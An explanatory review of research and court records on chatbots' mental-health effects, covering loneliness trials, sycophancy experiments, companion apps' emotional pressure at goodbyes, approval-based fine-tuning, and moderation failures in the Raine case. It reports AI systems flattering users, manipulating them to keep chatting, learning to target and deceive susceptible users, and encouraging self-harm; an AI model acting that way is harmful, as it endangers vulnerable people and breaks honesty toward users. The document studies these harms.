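A chatbot can pass many safety tests by refusing to continue. Morrin and colleagues doubt that this is harmless, and compare it to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. People who call crisis lines often improve during the call, and a sudden disconnection can interrupt that improvement. This evidence comes from conversations between people and may not apply to chatbots, but a test that counts every refusal as a success cannot show whether it does.

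They also point out that two people can write almost the same words when one is calm and open to doubt and the other is certain and hasn't slept. Some of the psychiatric patients at greatest risk say very little. Morrin and colleagues want researchers to ask people after a short conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to keep talking. The researchers would then find out how those people slept that night.

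## Experiments on the effects of chatbots on users

A test with a simulated user or an old transcript can show what a chatbot writes, but not how the reply affects the person who reads it. Following real users over time can show how they change, but other events in their lives may explain the change. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in which lonely adults tended to turn to chatbots and those who did tended to become lonelier, but an event such as a divorce could cause both. If researchers randomly assign users to chatbots, they spread such events about equally across the groups, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the chatbot.

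### Loneliness and attachment

In a four-week trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of the four measures.

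Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot more did worse. But participants chose how much to use it beyond what the study required, so this result has the same weakness as the 12-month study.

The trial can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier than they would be without them, because everyone in it used a chatbot. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the questions that the researchers registered in advance, which compare voice with text and personal tasks with other tasks. The trial could also have missed small effects. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ, and by convention a *d* of 0.2 is small. With about 327 people in each voice or text group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of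 roughly that size or more.

A much larger French trial did include people who were not assigned a chatbot. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that half of the trial's 12,365 adults had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest lived as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with life than the others, with more depressive feelings. They also ate alone more often and spent less time with friends and family. Osmonbekov gives no effect sizes, and the differences could be small, since in a trial this large even a difference of 0.04 standard deviations would be statistically significant.

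Smaller experiments have found that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no effect on it. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who chatted with a chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely right after each chat. They were also significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days, though on two others the gap was only about four points (*d* = 0.14) and could have been chance. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-year students texted a supportive chatbot, texted an unfamiliar student or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot improved their mood more than the journal did, but only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the students who texted each other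 had briefly met in person first, which may have helped.

These findings may be compatible, because the studies measured loneliness at different times. The one-week study measured it minutes after a conversation, when users had just had some company. The French trial asked about it at the end of a month, by which time the chats may have replaced some time with friends. A chatbot might also help a housebound widower more than a student in a hall of residence, and the UBC researchers suggest that isolated older people could benefit more.

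Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard the chatbot tried to befriend the user. At each step a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, *v*, that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added a chosen amount of it:

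*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

The model was warm, joked and claimed to have feelings at λ = +1, and was cold and formal at −1. The median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28 by the same measure.

In one experiment, 2,028 UK adults were each assigned a chatbot with one of five warmth settings and asked to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, people with the friendlier versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended and felt about ten points better understood than those with the colder ones. The friendlier versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only four points more by the twentieth. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health compared with a second group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation in the month.

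Participants' sadness at parting rose mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. This is some evidence of mild dependence, but being a little sorry that a study is over is much less severe than the attachment Sewell Setzer's mother describes in her son.

### A chatbot built for treatment

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College had been developing with clinicians since 2019. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms among the 106 users fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and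 19% for eating disorders.

These percentages compare users with themselves at the start, so they overstate what Therabot did. People tend to join a trial when they feel bad, and many would have felt better a month later anyway. The Therabot group improved more than the waiting-list group, but waiting is discouraging, and part of the advantage may come from getting any attention at all. Heinz and colleagues want the next trial to compare Therabot with another active treatment. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used that kind of design in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires alone.

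The Therabot trial excluded anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to its registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression anxiety and eating disorders*. Alexander Taylor's diagnoses would probably have excluded him, and Adam Raine was too young to take part.

Even so, staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and they corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. Heinz and colleagues report that participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each. That is about 26,000 in all, or roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages they sent. This low rate would still mean a bad reply every two or three weeks for someone like Bowen Wan, who exchanged about 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, and nobody would be there to correct it.

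The result therefore reflects the combined effect of the chatbot and its supervisors. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, told Digital Health Insights that no generative AI agent is "ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". The trial provides little evidence about the effects of ChatGPT, and even less about those of a companion persona.

### Flattery and judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how sycophancy affects users' judgment. In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or didn't. On a seven-point scale, those with the sycophantic chatbot came away about one point more convinced that they were in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

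In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The effects were larger, both on feeling in the right (1.6 to 2.1 points) and on willingness to make amends (1.0 to 1.3 points). They did not differ significantly with the reply's tone, warm or machine-like, or with whether participants thought a person had written it. A label reminding users that they are talking to an AI might therefore do little to reduce the effects of flattery.

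The choice of comparison probably enlarged these effects. In the imagined disputes, the comparison reply agreed with a crowd that had judged the user to be wrong, so the measured difference includes the effects of both flattery and criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot that presented several sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that some of the effect Cheng measured came from the chatbot that disagreed.

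Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth was given no chatbot. At the end, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social contact than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, *d* = 0.20). They spent no less time with other people, but they had become nearly as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

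When 500 other participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Cheng's participants also rated the flattering replies higher. Developers use ratings like these, along with other data, in fine-tuning.

These experiments don't show that flattery can produce a delusion. Cheng and colleagues' results do make it more plausible that ChatGPT's agreement strengthened what Stein-Erik Soelberg already believed, since ordinary adults' views shifted noticeably after eight turns and he talked with it for months. But they deliberately asked about fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit distress, as they explain in a 2025 version of their paper, and persecutory beliefs may respond to agreement quite differently from opinions about such conflicts.

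### Pressure at the goodbye

Companion apps can also discourage users from ending a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sources of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

The researchers then audited six popular apps, collecting each app's replies to 200 goodbyes. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages, except for the farewells, which the researchers had prepared. After only four exchanges, 59% of PolyBuzz's replies used emotional pressure, as did 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers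 the share to 31%.

The category of manipulative replies is broad. About a third merely suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also say. In about 5% of replies from the five apps that used pressure, the chatbot refused to let the user go, for example by describing how it grabbed their arm.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 US adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion responded with one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants knew they could then leave or stay as long as they liked, though the software allowed at most ten more minutes.

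| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hint of something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The hint had a large effect (*d* = 1.02 for time). De Freitas and colleagues write that such tactics raised engagement "by up to 14x", which fits the number of messages but makes the effect sound larger than the extra time people stayed, which was 1 minute and 22 seconds. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while the other replies drew more messages partly by making people angry. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among those who wrote back, three in four repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.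 In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

The researchers excluded 17 people for failing a comprehension question and no one for health reasons. But the participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and few could have believed that it needed them. The reply "I exist solely for you" had the weakest effect of the five. It might have a much stronger effect on someone who thinks of the chatbot as a partner and has nobody else to talk to at the time.

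### Average benefits and rare harm

A trial reports an average, which can hide a disaster. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot for a month. On a 100-point scale of distress, 9,999 of them improve by four points and one gets worse by 60. The average improvement is

(9,999 × 4 − 60) / 10,000 = 3.99

which looks the same as if everyone had benefited. In practice the worst case may not appear in the average at all, because someone who has died or is in a psychiatric ward doesn't fill in the final questionnaire.

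The trial would probably not have included that person. If a harm affects a fraction *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants suffers it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chances for a harm that affects one user in 10,000 during the trial are as follows.

| Trial | People assigned to regular chatbot use | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot (Heinz and colleagues) | 106 | 1% |
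| OpenAI and MIT (Fang and colleagues) | 981 | 9% |
| UK, four weeks (Kirk and colleagues) | 2,028 | 18% |
| France (Osmonbekov) | about 6,180 | 46% |

If one user in 10,000 had a crisis, a trial would need about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. One case would prove little, since people also become psychotic or suicidal without a chatbot. If chatbot use doubled the rate from one in 10,000 to two, a trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yet that increase would mean 100,000 extra crises among a billion users. Vanderbilt's rate of 13 cases per 100,000 patients is of the same order of magnitude as one in 10,000, though it measures something else.

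For the same reason, these trials would almost certainly not detect a benefit as rare as a chatbot talking one user in 10,000 out of suicide.

Real trials are even less sensitive than the table suggests, because the risk isn't spread evenly across users. Most trials of digital treatments for depression and anxiety exclude people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, for good ethical reasons. The large trials of loneliness and sycophancy recruited from the general population and did not seek out people at high risk. If most of the harm falls on people who are psychotic, manic or suicidal, even a very large trial could miss it if few of them took part.

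The amount of use also differs. Therabot's users averaged 6.2 hours over four weeks, while Raine, by his parents' count, was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. No ethics committee would let researchers assign a depressed teenager to use a sycophantic chatbot that much.

Only the chatbot companies have enough users to run a trial of the necessary size. OpenAI could assign half a million consenting adults to two versions of ChatGPT, one of which agrees with users less often, and compare what happened to the two groups. It would need permission to check participants' hospital and death records, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, found another chatbot or died.

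## How fine-tuning can produce harmful replies

OpenAI tests versions of ChatGPT on groups of users, partly to learn which replies they like and whether they come back. In April 2025 one version did well in such a test but was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. The episode is the best public evidence that a change in training can make a general assistant more sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about the individual deaths and delusions, nearly all of which involved other versions.

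### How training on approval favours validation

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to give replies that earn a high reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company uses many reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful and liked by users. The weight it gives each signal affects how the model behaves.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. A man writes that his colleagues are secretly working against him. A challenging reply asks what he has seen and suggests some ordinary explanations. A validating reply tells him to trust his instincts. Suppose expert graders give the challenging reply 0.8 for quality and the validating one 0.5, while users like him give them 0.4 and 0.9 for approval. The developer combines the two scores:

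reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

The challenging reply scores 0.8 − 0.4*w* and the validating one scores 0.5 + 0.4*w*, so they tie when *w* is 0.375. When *w* is 0.3, the challenging reply scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.62. When *w* is 0.45, the scores are reversed, and training pushes the model towards telling the man he is right, even though the graders haven't changed their minds and nobody has decided that the chatbot should encourage suspicion.

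The order flips only where quality and approval conflict. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg approves of the correct answer, so a higher *w* does no harm. Average scores across all conversations may therefore hardly change, while replies get worse for the people whose beliefs most need questioning. Users also press thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply, and won't go back to change the rating if they lose their job a month later.

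Repeated agreement can build a false belief even in someone who reasons well. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that his colleagues are plotting. He believes the chatbot is well informed and three times as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one. Each agreement then triples the odds, so four agreements make him 81% sure. He has calculated correctly from a wrong assumption about the chatbot. If it would have agreed either way, its agreement is no evidence, and he should still be at 5%.

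### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had made several major changes to its personality since releasing it in May 2024. For the April 2025 update, the company combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies.

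The strongest candidate versions went into an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

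The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off. In their view, it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Accounts differ on how clearly the team warned the company. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which would mean that OpenAI overruled a specific warning.

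A formal test might have shown whether the model was sycophantic, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. The results of its other tests looked good, so OpenAI released the model.

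OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users complained almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

On 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later it added that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the invented example, this would be a rise in *w*. It also acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company called this an early assessment. Neither account included results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so how much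 each change contributed remains unknown.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let personality problems block a launch. But the version it restored, GG, from late March, was also flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

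HH was available for only about five days, so it can explain very few of the known cases. Adam Raine died two weeks before its release and had been receiving troubling replies since December. Eugene Torres asked about simulation theory in May and Zane Shamblin died in July, both after HH was withdrawn. If training on approval contributed to those conversations, it did so through versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI considered acceptable.

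The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Some had grown attached to it. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers could keep using the model, so a companion app could still have run on it after that date.

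### Models that learn whom to manipulate

When a company changes several things at once, it can't easily tell which one caused the harm, but researchers can isolate one change by training models themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that started with Llama-3-8B, a small open model that already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot to write more of the replies these simulated users liked and fewer of those they disliked, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

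In one setting, the user treated the chatbot as a therapist, confided a temptation such as drugs, theft or violence, and gave better ratings when the chatbot supported the idea. The model almost always answered responsibly at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the harmful behaviour.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible. Text descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and everyone else as independent. The trained model encouraged the susceptible users to do harmful things and gave the others sound advice.

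Such a small minority can have this effect because training compares replies to the same message. In the invented example, with *w* at 0.5, the validating reply to the suspicious man now scores 0.7 and the challenging one 0.6. Suppose that 98% of users instead give the challenging reply 0.7 for approval and the validating one 0.4, so that the total scores for these users are 0.75 and 0.45. A model that had to treat everyone alike would earn far more by challenging them all. But a model that can tell the two groups apart earns the most by challenging the 98% and validating the 2%. Its average reward is only 0.002 higher than if it challenged everyone, a difference that a developer watching the total might never notice.

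Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, since the model trained on users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original. Adding conventional safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Having another model filter out conversations it judged harmful before training worked better. But in a travel-booking task, the chatbot trained on filtered conversations learned to talk users out of the trip, instead of claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, as it did without the filter.

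These results depend on simulated users that the researchers designed to reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues show what training does if such people exist, but they don't show how many real users press thumbs-up when a chatbot encourages a relapse. The user descriptions also gave unusually obvious cues, although the effect persisted when they no longer called anyone gullible. There is no evidence that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people in this way. Testing this would require sending it the same request from users who differ only in how dependent they seem.

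### Choosing replies that keep people writing

Chai Research, which makes the app the Belgian man used to talk to Eliza, published results from real users in March 2023, the month he died. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to predict whether a reply would keep someone writing. For each turn, the chatbot generated several candidate replies, usually four, and the software showed the user the one with the highest predicted score. This selects among replies without changing the chatbot itself, but the researchers describe it as a first step towards training the chatbot on the same score.

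The researchers labelled the data automatically from 50 million partial conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. In another, it counted as good if the user didn't ask for a different one. They tested both signals, and a combination of them, on new users for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
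|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three signals, the one that produced the longest conversations was the worst at bringing people back. A company can therefore reward "engagement" in quite different ways, and a chatbot that keeps people talking for hours is not necessarily the most profitable.

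None of these signals measures whether the user is better off. Someone who sends ten more messages because he is frightened counts the same as someone who sends ten more because he is enjoying a story. If a persona tells a suicidal man that they will be together in paradise and he replies, the software labels the persona's message a success. Irvine and colleagues did not measure harmful replies or establish that Eliza used this system.

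### Training for warmth

Developers can also make a model more validating without rewarding approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style meant to preserve their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and then asked the models questions with verifiable answers.

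The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on every test. The share of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise was 7.4 points, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

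The same researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general wasn't the cause. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on most tests of knowledge and mathematics. They refused harmful requests as often too, so a developer who ran only those checks would have seen little wrong.

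Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from human writing, in which warm people often avoid contradicting someone who is upset. A model trained to imitate their warmth may pick up this habit too. In the preliminary version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) got a similar but weaker and less consistent effect merely by asking two models in the system prompt to be warm. A companion app could therefore make an ordinary model less accurate just by giving it an affectionate persona.

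These were single factual questions, not months of conversation with someone who is ill. A wrong answer about the shape of the Earth is much easier to score than a reply to a man who thinks he is being watched. But Bowen Wan's questions about her medication had medical answers, and she asked a chatbot she regarded as a friend.

### What the Raine family alleges about testing and rules

Adam Raine's parents blame ChatGPT's replies to their son on decisions at OpenAI rather than an accident of training. In the *First Amended Complaint*, from October 2025, their lawyers allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's release up to 13 May 2024, one day before Google was due to present a new Gemini model. Relying on press reports, they say that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They quote an employee as saying, "We basically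 failed at the process."

Some of the employees' remarks concern the team that tests for catastrophic risks, so a longer review might not have looked at how the model treated a lonely teenager. OpenAI still had no release test for sycophancy eleven months later, when it was in less of a hurry. In the complaint, the lawyers make a more relevant allegation about the kind of test OpenAI used. They allege that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4o got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. They attribute the difference to conversation length, but harder questions in the second set could also explain part of it.

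OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. This could be true even if the family is right about the single messages. The test records would show whether any of the test conversations resembled Adam's.

The parents also allege that OpenAI twice loosened its rules on suicide. From 2022, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which instructed ChatGPT to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered it instead in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

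The lawyers overstate both changes. They describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its wording covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a teenager who says he feels numb isn't asking for that. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint from the family's side, says the February revision reduced the ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to "take care". Yet according to the complaint itself, the revised document said ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". TIME also reports that such an instruction remained elsewhere in the document.

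The rule against quitting the conversation may explain why ChatGPT kept talking to Adam after he described his attempts, and it isn't clear that ending the conversation would have been safer. The rule doesn't explain ChatGPT's advice to hide the sign of his plan or its offer to help with a farewell letter. The rules in force at the time prohibited encouraging self-harm, so the model failed to follow them in those replies.

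The summary links the February revision to Adam's decline. Self-harm language appeared in 1.6% of his chats in January and 17% in April, but worsening depression could also produce that rise. A new rule also doesn't change a model until the company trains the model to follow it or puts it in the system prompt, and the document's date doesn't show when that happened.

In its public statement, OpenAI says it has safeguards for sensitive conversations, especially with teenagers, and continues to improve ChatGPT's training. The statement doesn't cover the wording of the rules.

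### Other explanations for the replies

Some of the harmful replies look more like fiction than flattery. No user would have rewarded Gemini for telling Vidhay Reddy to die, and the missions it invented for Jonathan Gavalas follow the plot of a spy novel. Irvine and colleagues deliberately gave Chai's chatbot this influence by fine-tuning it on novels, because ordinary dialogue made it bland. The influence of fiction can explain the paradise that Eliza promised and a persona's declarations of love. It does not explain well ChatGPT's praise of Wan's "avoidance strategy", which sounds like something a supportive coach would say.

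Language models also gave harmful replies before ChatGPT had thumbs buttons. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its language model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. A model can therefore be dangerous to a person in crisis because nobody has trained it to be careful, even if it was never rewarded for pleasing users.

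Stored memory gives a model more personal information to use in its replies. The Raine complaint alleges that ChatGPT built a detailed profile of Adam's beliefs and tastes and used it to keep him engaged, but ignored the accumulated evidence of his suicidal intent. Both could be true if the model had learned to use its memory to adjust its tone but not to recognize danger. OpenAI says that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect. Memory can't be essential to harmful conversations, since Thongbue Wongbandue's entire conversation would have fitted easily in a context window.

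Conversation length is a stronger alternative explanation. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged, in a post that the complaint quotes, that as an exchange grows "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This fits Sam Nelson's last weeks, when ChatGPT recognised an overdose and then gradually went back to giving drug advice over ten hours. But the effect of length depends on training, since some models became safer as test conversations went on.

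Finally, the users may explain the pattern more than the model does. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that an existing psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then makes the illness worse. People who want validation may also seek out the warmest model. GPT-4o was the default on the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would appear in most case reports even if it were no worse than its competitors. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but without comparable searches for other chatbots, that number doesn't show that ChatGPT was more dangerous.

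When Moore and colleagues replayed identical messages from real users, delusional behaviour was about three times as common in GPT-4o's replies as in GPT-5.4's. Selection can explain who got hurt, but it can't explain this difference, which must come from how OpenAI built and trained the models.

### Training as a remedy

The lower scores of recent models show that developers can remove much of this behaviour. The replay test used the developer interface, so most of the improvement probably comes from the models themselves.

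Developers can train away a habit whether the model learned it from novels or from users' thumbs-up ratings, so their success in doing so doesn't show that training on approval caused the problem. The differences between successive models are more suggestive. GPT-4 Turbo showed less delusional behaviour than its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the rate fell again with GPT-5.4. Something OpenAI changed between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o seems to have increased the behaviour. A greater emphasis on pleasing users may well be the cause, but the two models differ in many other ways.

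A better score can also mislead. When Williams and colleagues added safety examples, their model scored better but kept harming the users it had learned to target. Replays of real conversations are less likely to mislead in this way than lists of standard questions, because they contain the cues that a vulnerable person actually gives, but they cover only 18 people.

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to make its models warmer again. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, two months after GPT-5's release, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says people come back because ChatGPT is useful.

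OpenAI says that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Based on the Oxford experiments on warmth, this should have made the models more likely to agree with false beliefs, but GPT-5.2 grew safer in longer conversations with a simulated deluded user. Developers may be able to train a model to be friendly without making it agree with everything, if they test for both. However, the developer version of GPT-5.2 used in those simulated conversations may have been less warm than the "Friendly" setting that ChatGPT users can choose.

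## What moderation systems caught and missed

Even when a model generates a harmful reply, moderation can still block it or bring in someone who can help. Moderation has four steps: setting a rule, detecting conversations that fall under it, responding and, in serious cases, deciding whether to tell a relative or the police. Each step has failed in at least one well-documented case.

### Meta's rules on romantic talk with children

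In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News. They also allowed a chatbot to compliment a child's attractiveness, and one example involved an eight-year-old. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

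Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said ban sexualised role-play between adults and minors. But according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with the company's chief ethicist. Both accounts could be true, because a company can ban something in its general policy and permit it in the examples of a detailed manual. The people who grade replies are more likely to work from the manual.

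A contractor who followed these standards would have marked a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable, and a classifier trained on such grades would have learned to allow such replies. The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots wrote them. Stone acknowledged that enforcement was inconsistent, and the company declined to give Reuters the revised version.

### Flagged messages in the Raine case

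OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in Adam Raine's conversations for self-harm, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. It flagged 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, the month he died. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

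OpenAI may not have had these scores at the time. The lawyers write that its systems tracked Adam "in real-time", but they attribute at least one score to the Moderation API, a tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. The news site Tech Policy Press reported that the same counts were in the original complaint, which was filed before OpenAI would normally have had to hand over internal records. The lawyers may therefore have run Adam's messages through the tool themselves. If so, the counts show what OpenAI could have detected, not what its systems recorded while he was alive.

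The number of flags also has to be compared with the number of messages. At its peak, the exchange exceeded 650 messages a day, or about 4,550 a week, so 20 flags a week would be fewer than one per 200 messages. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless messages would produce about as many flags for someone who wrote that much about homework. Adam's flagged messages stand out because of what they said when read together, including his reports of several suicide attempts. On the last night, he sent a photograph connected with his plan, and the Moderation API scored it at 0% for self-harm, presumably because it assessed the picture without the months of messages that explained it.

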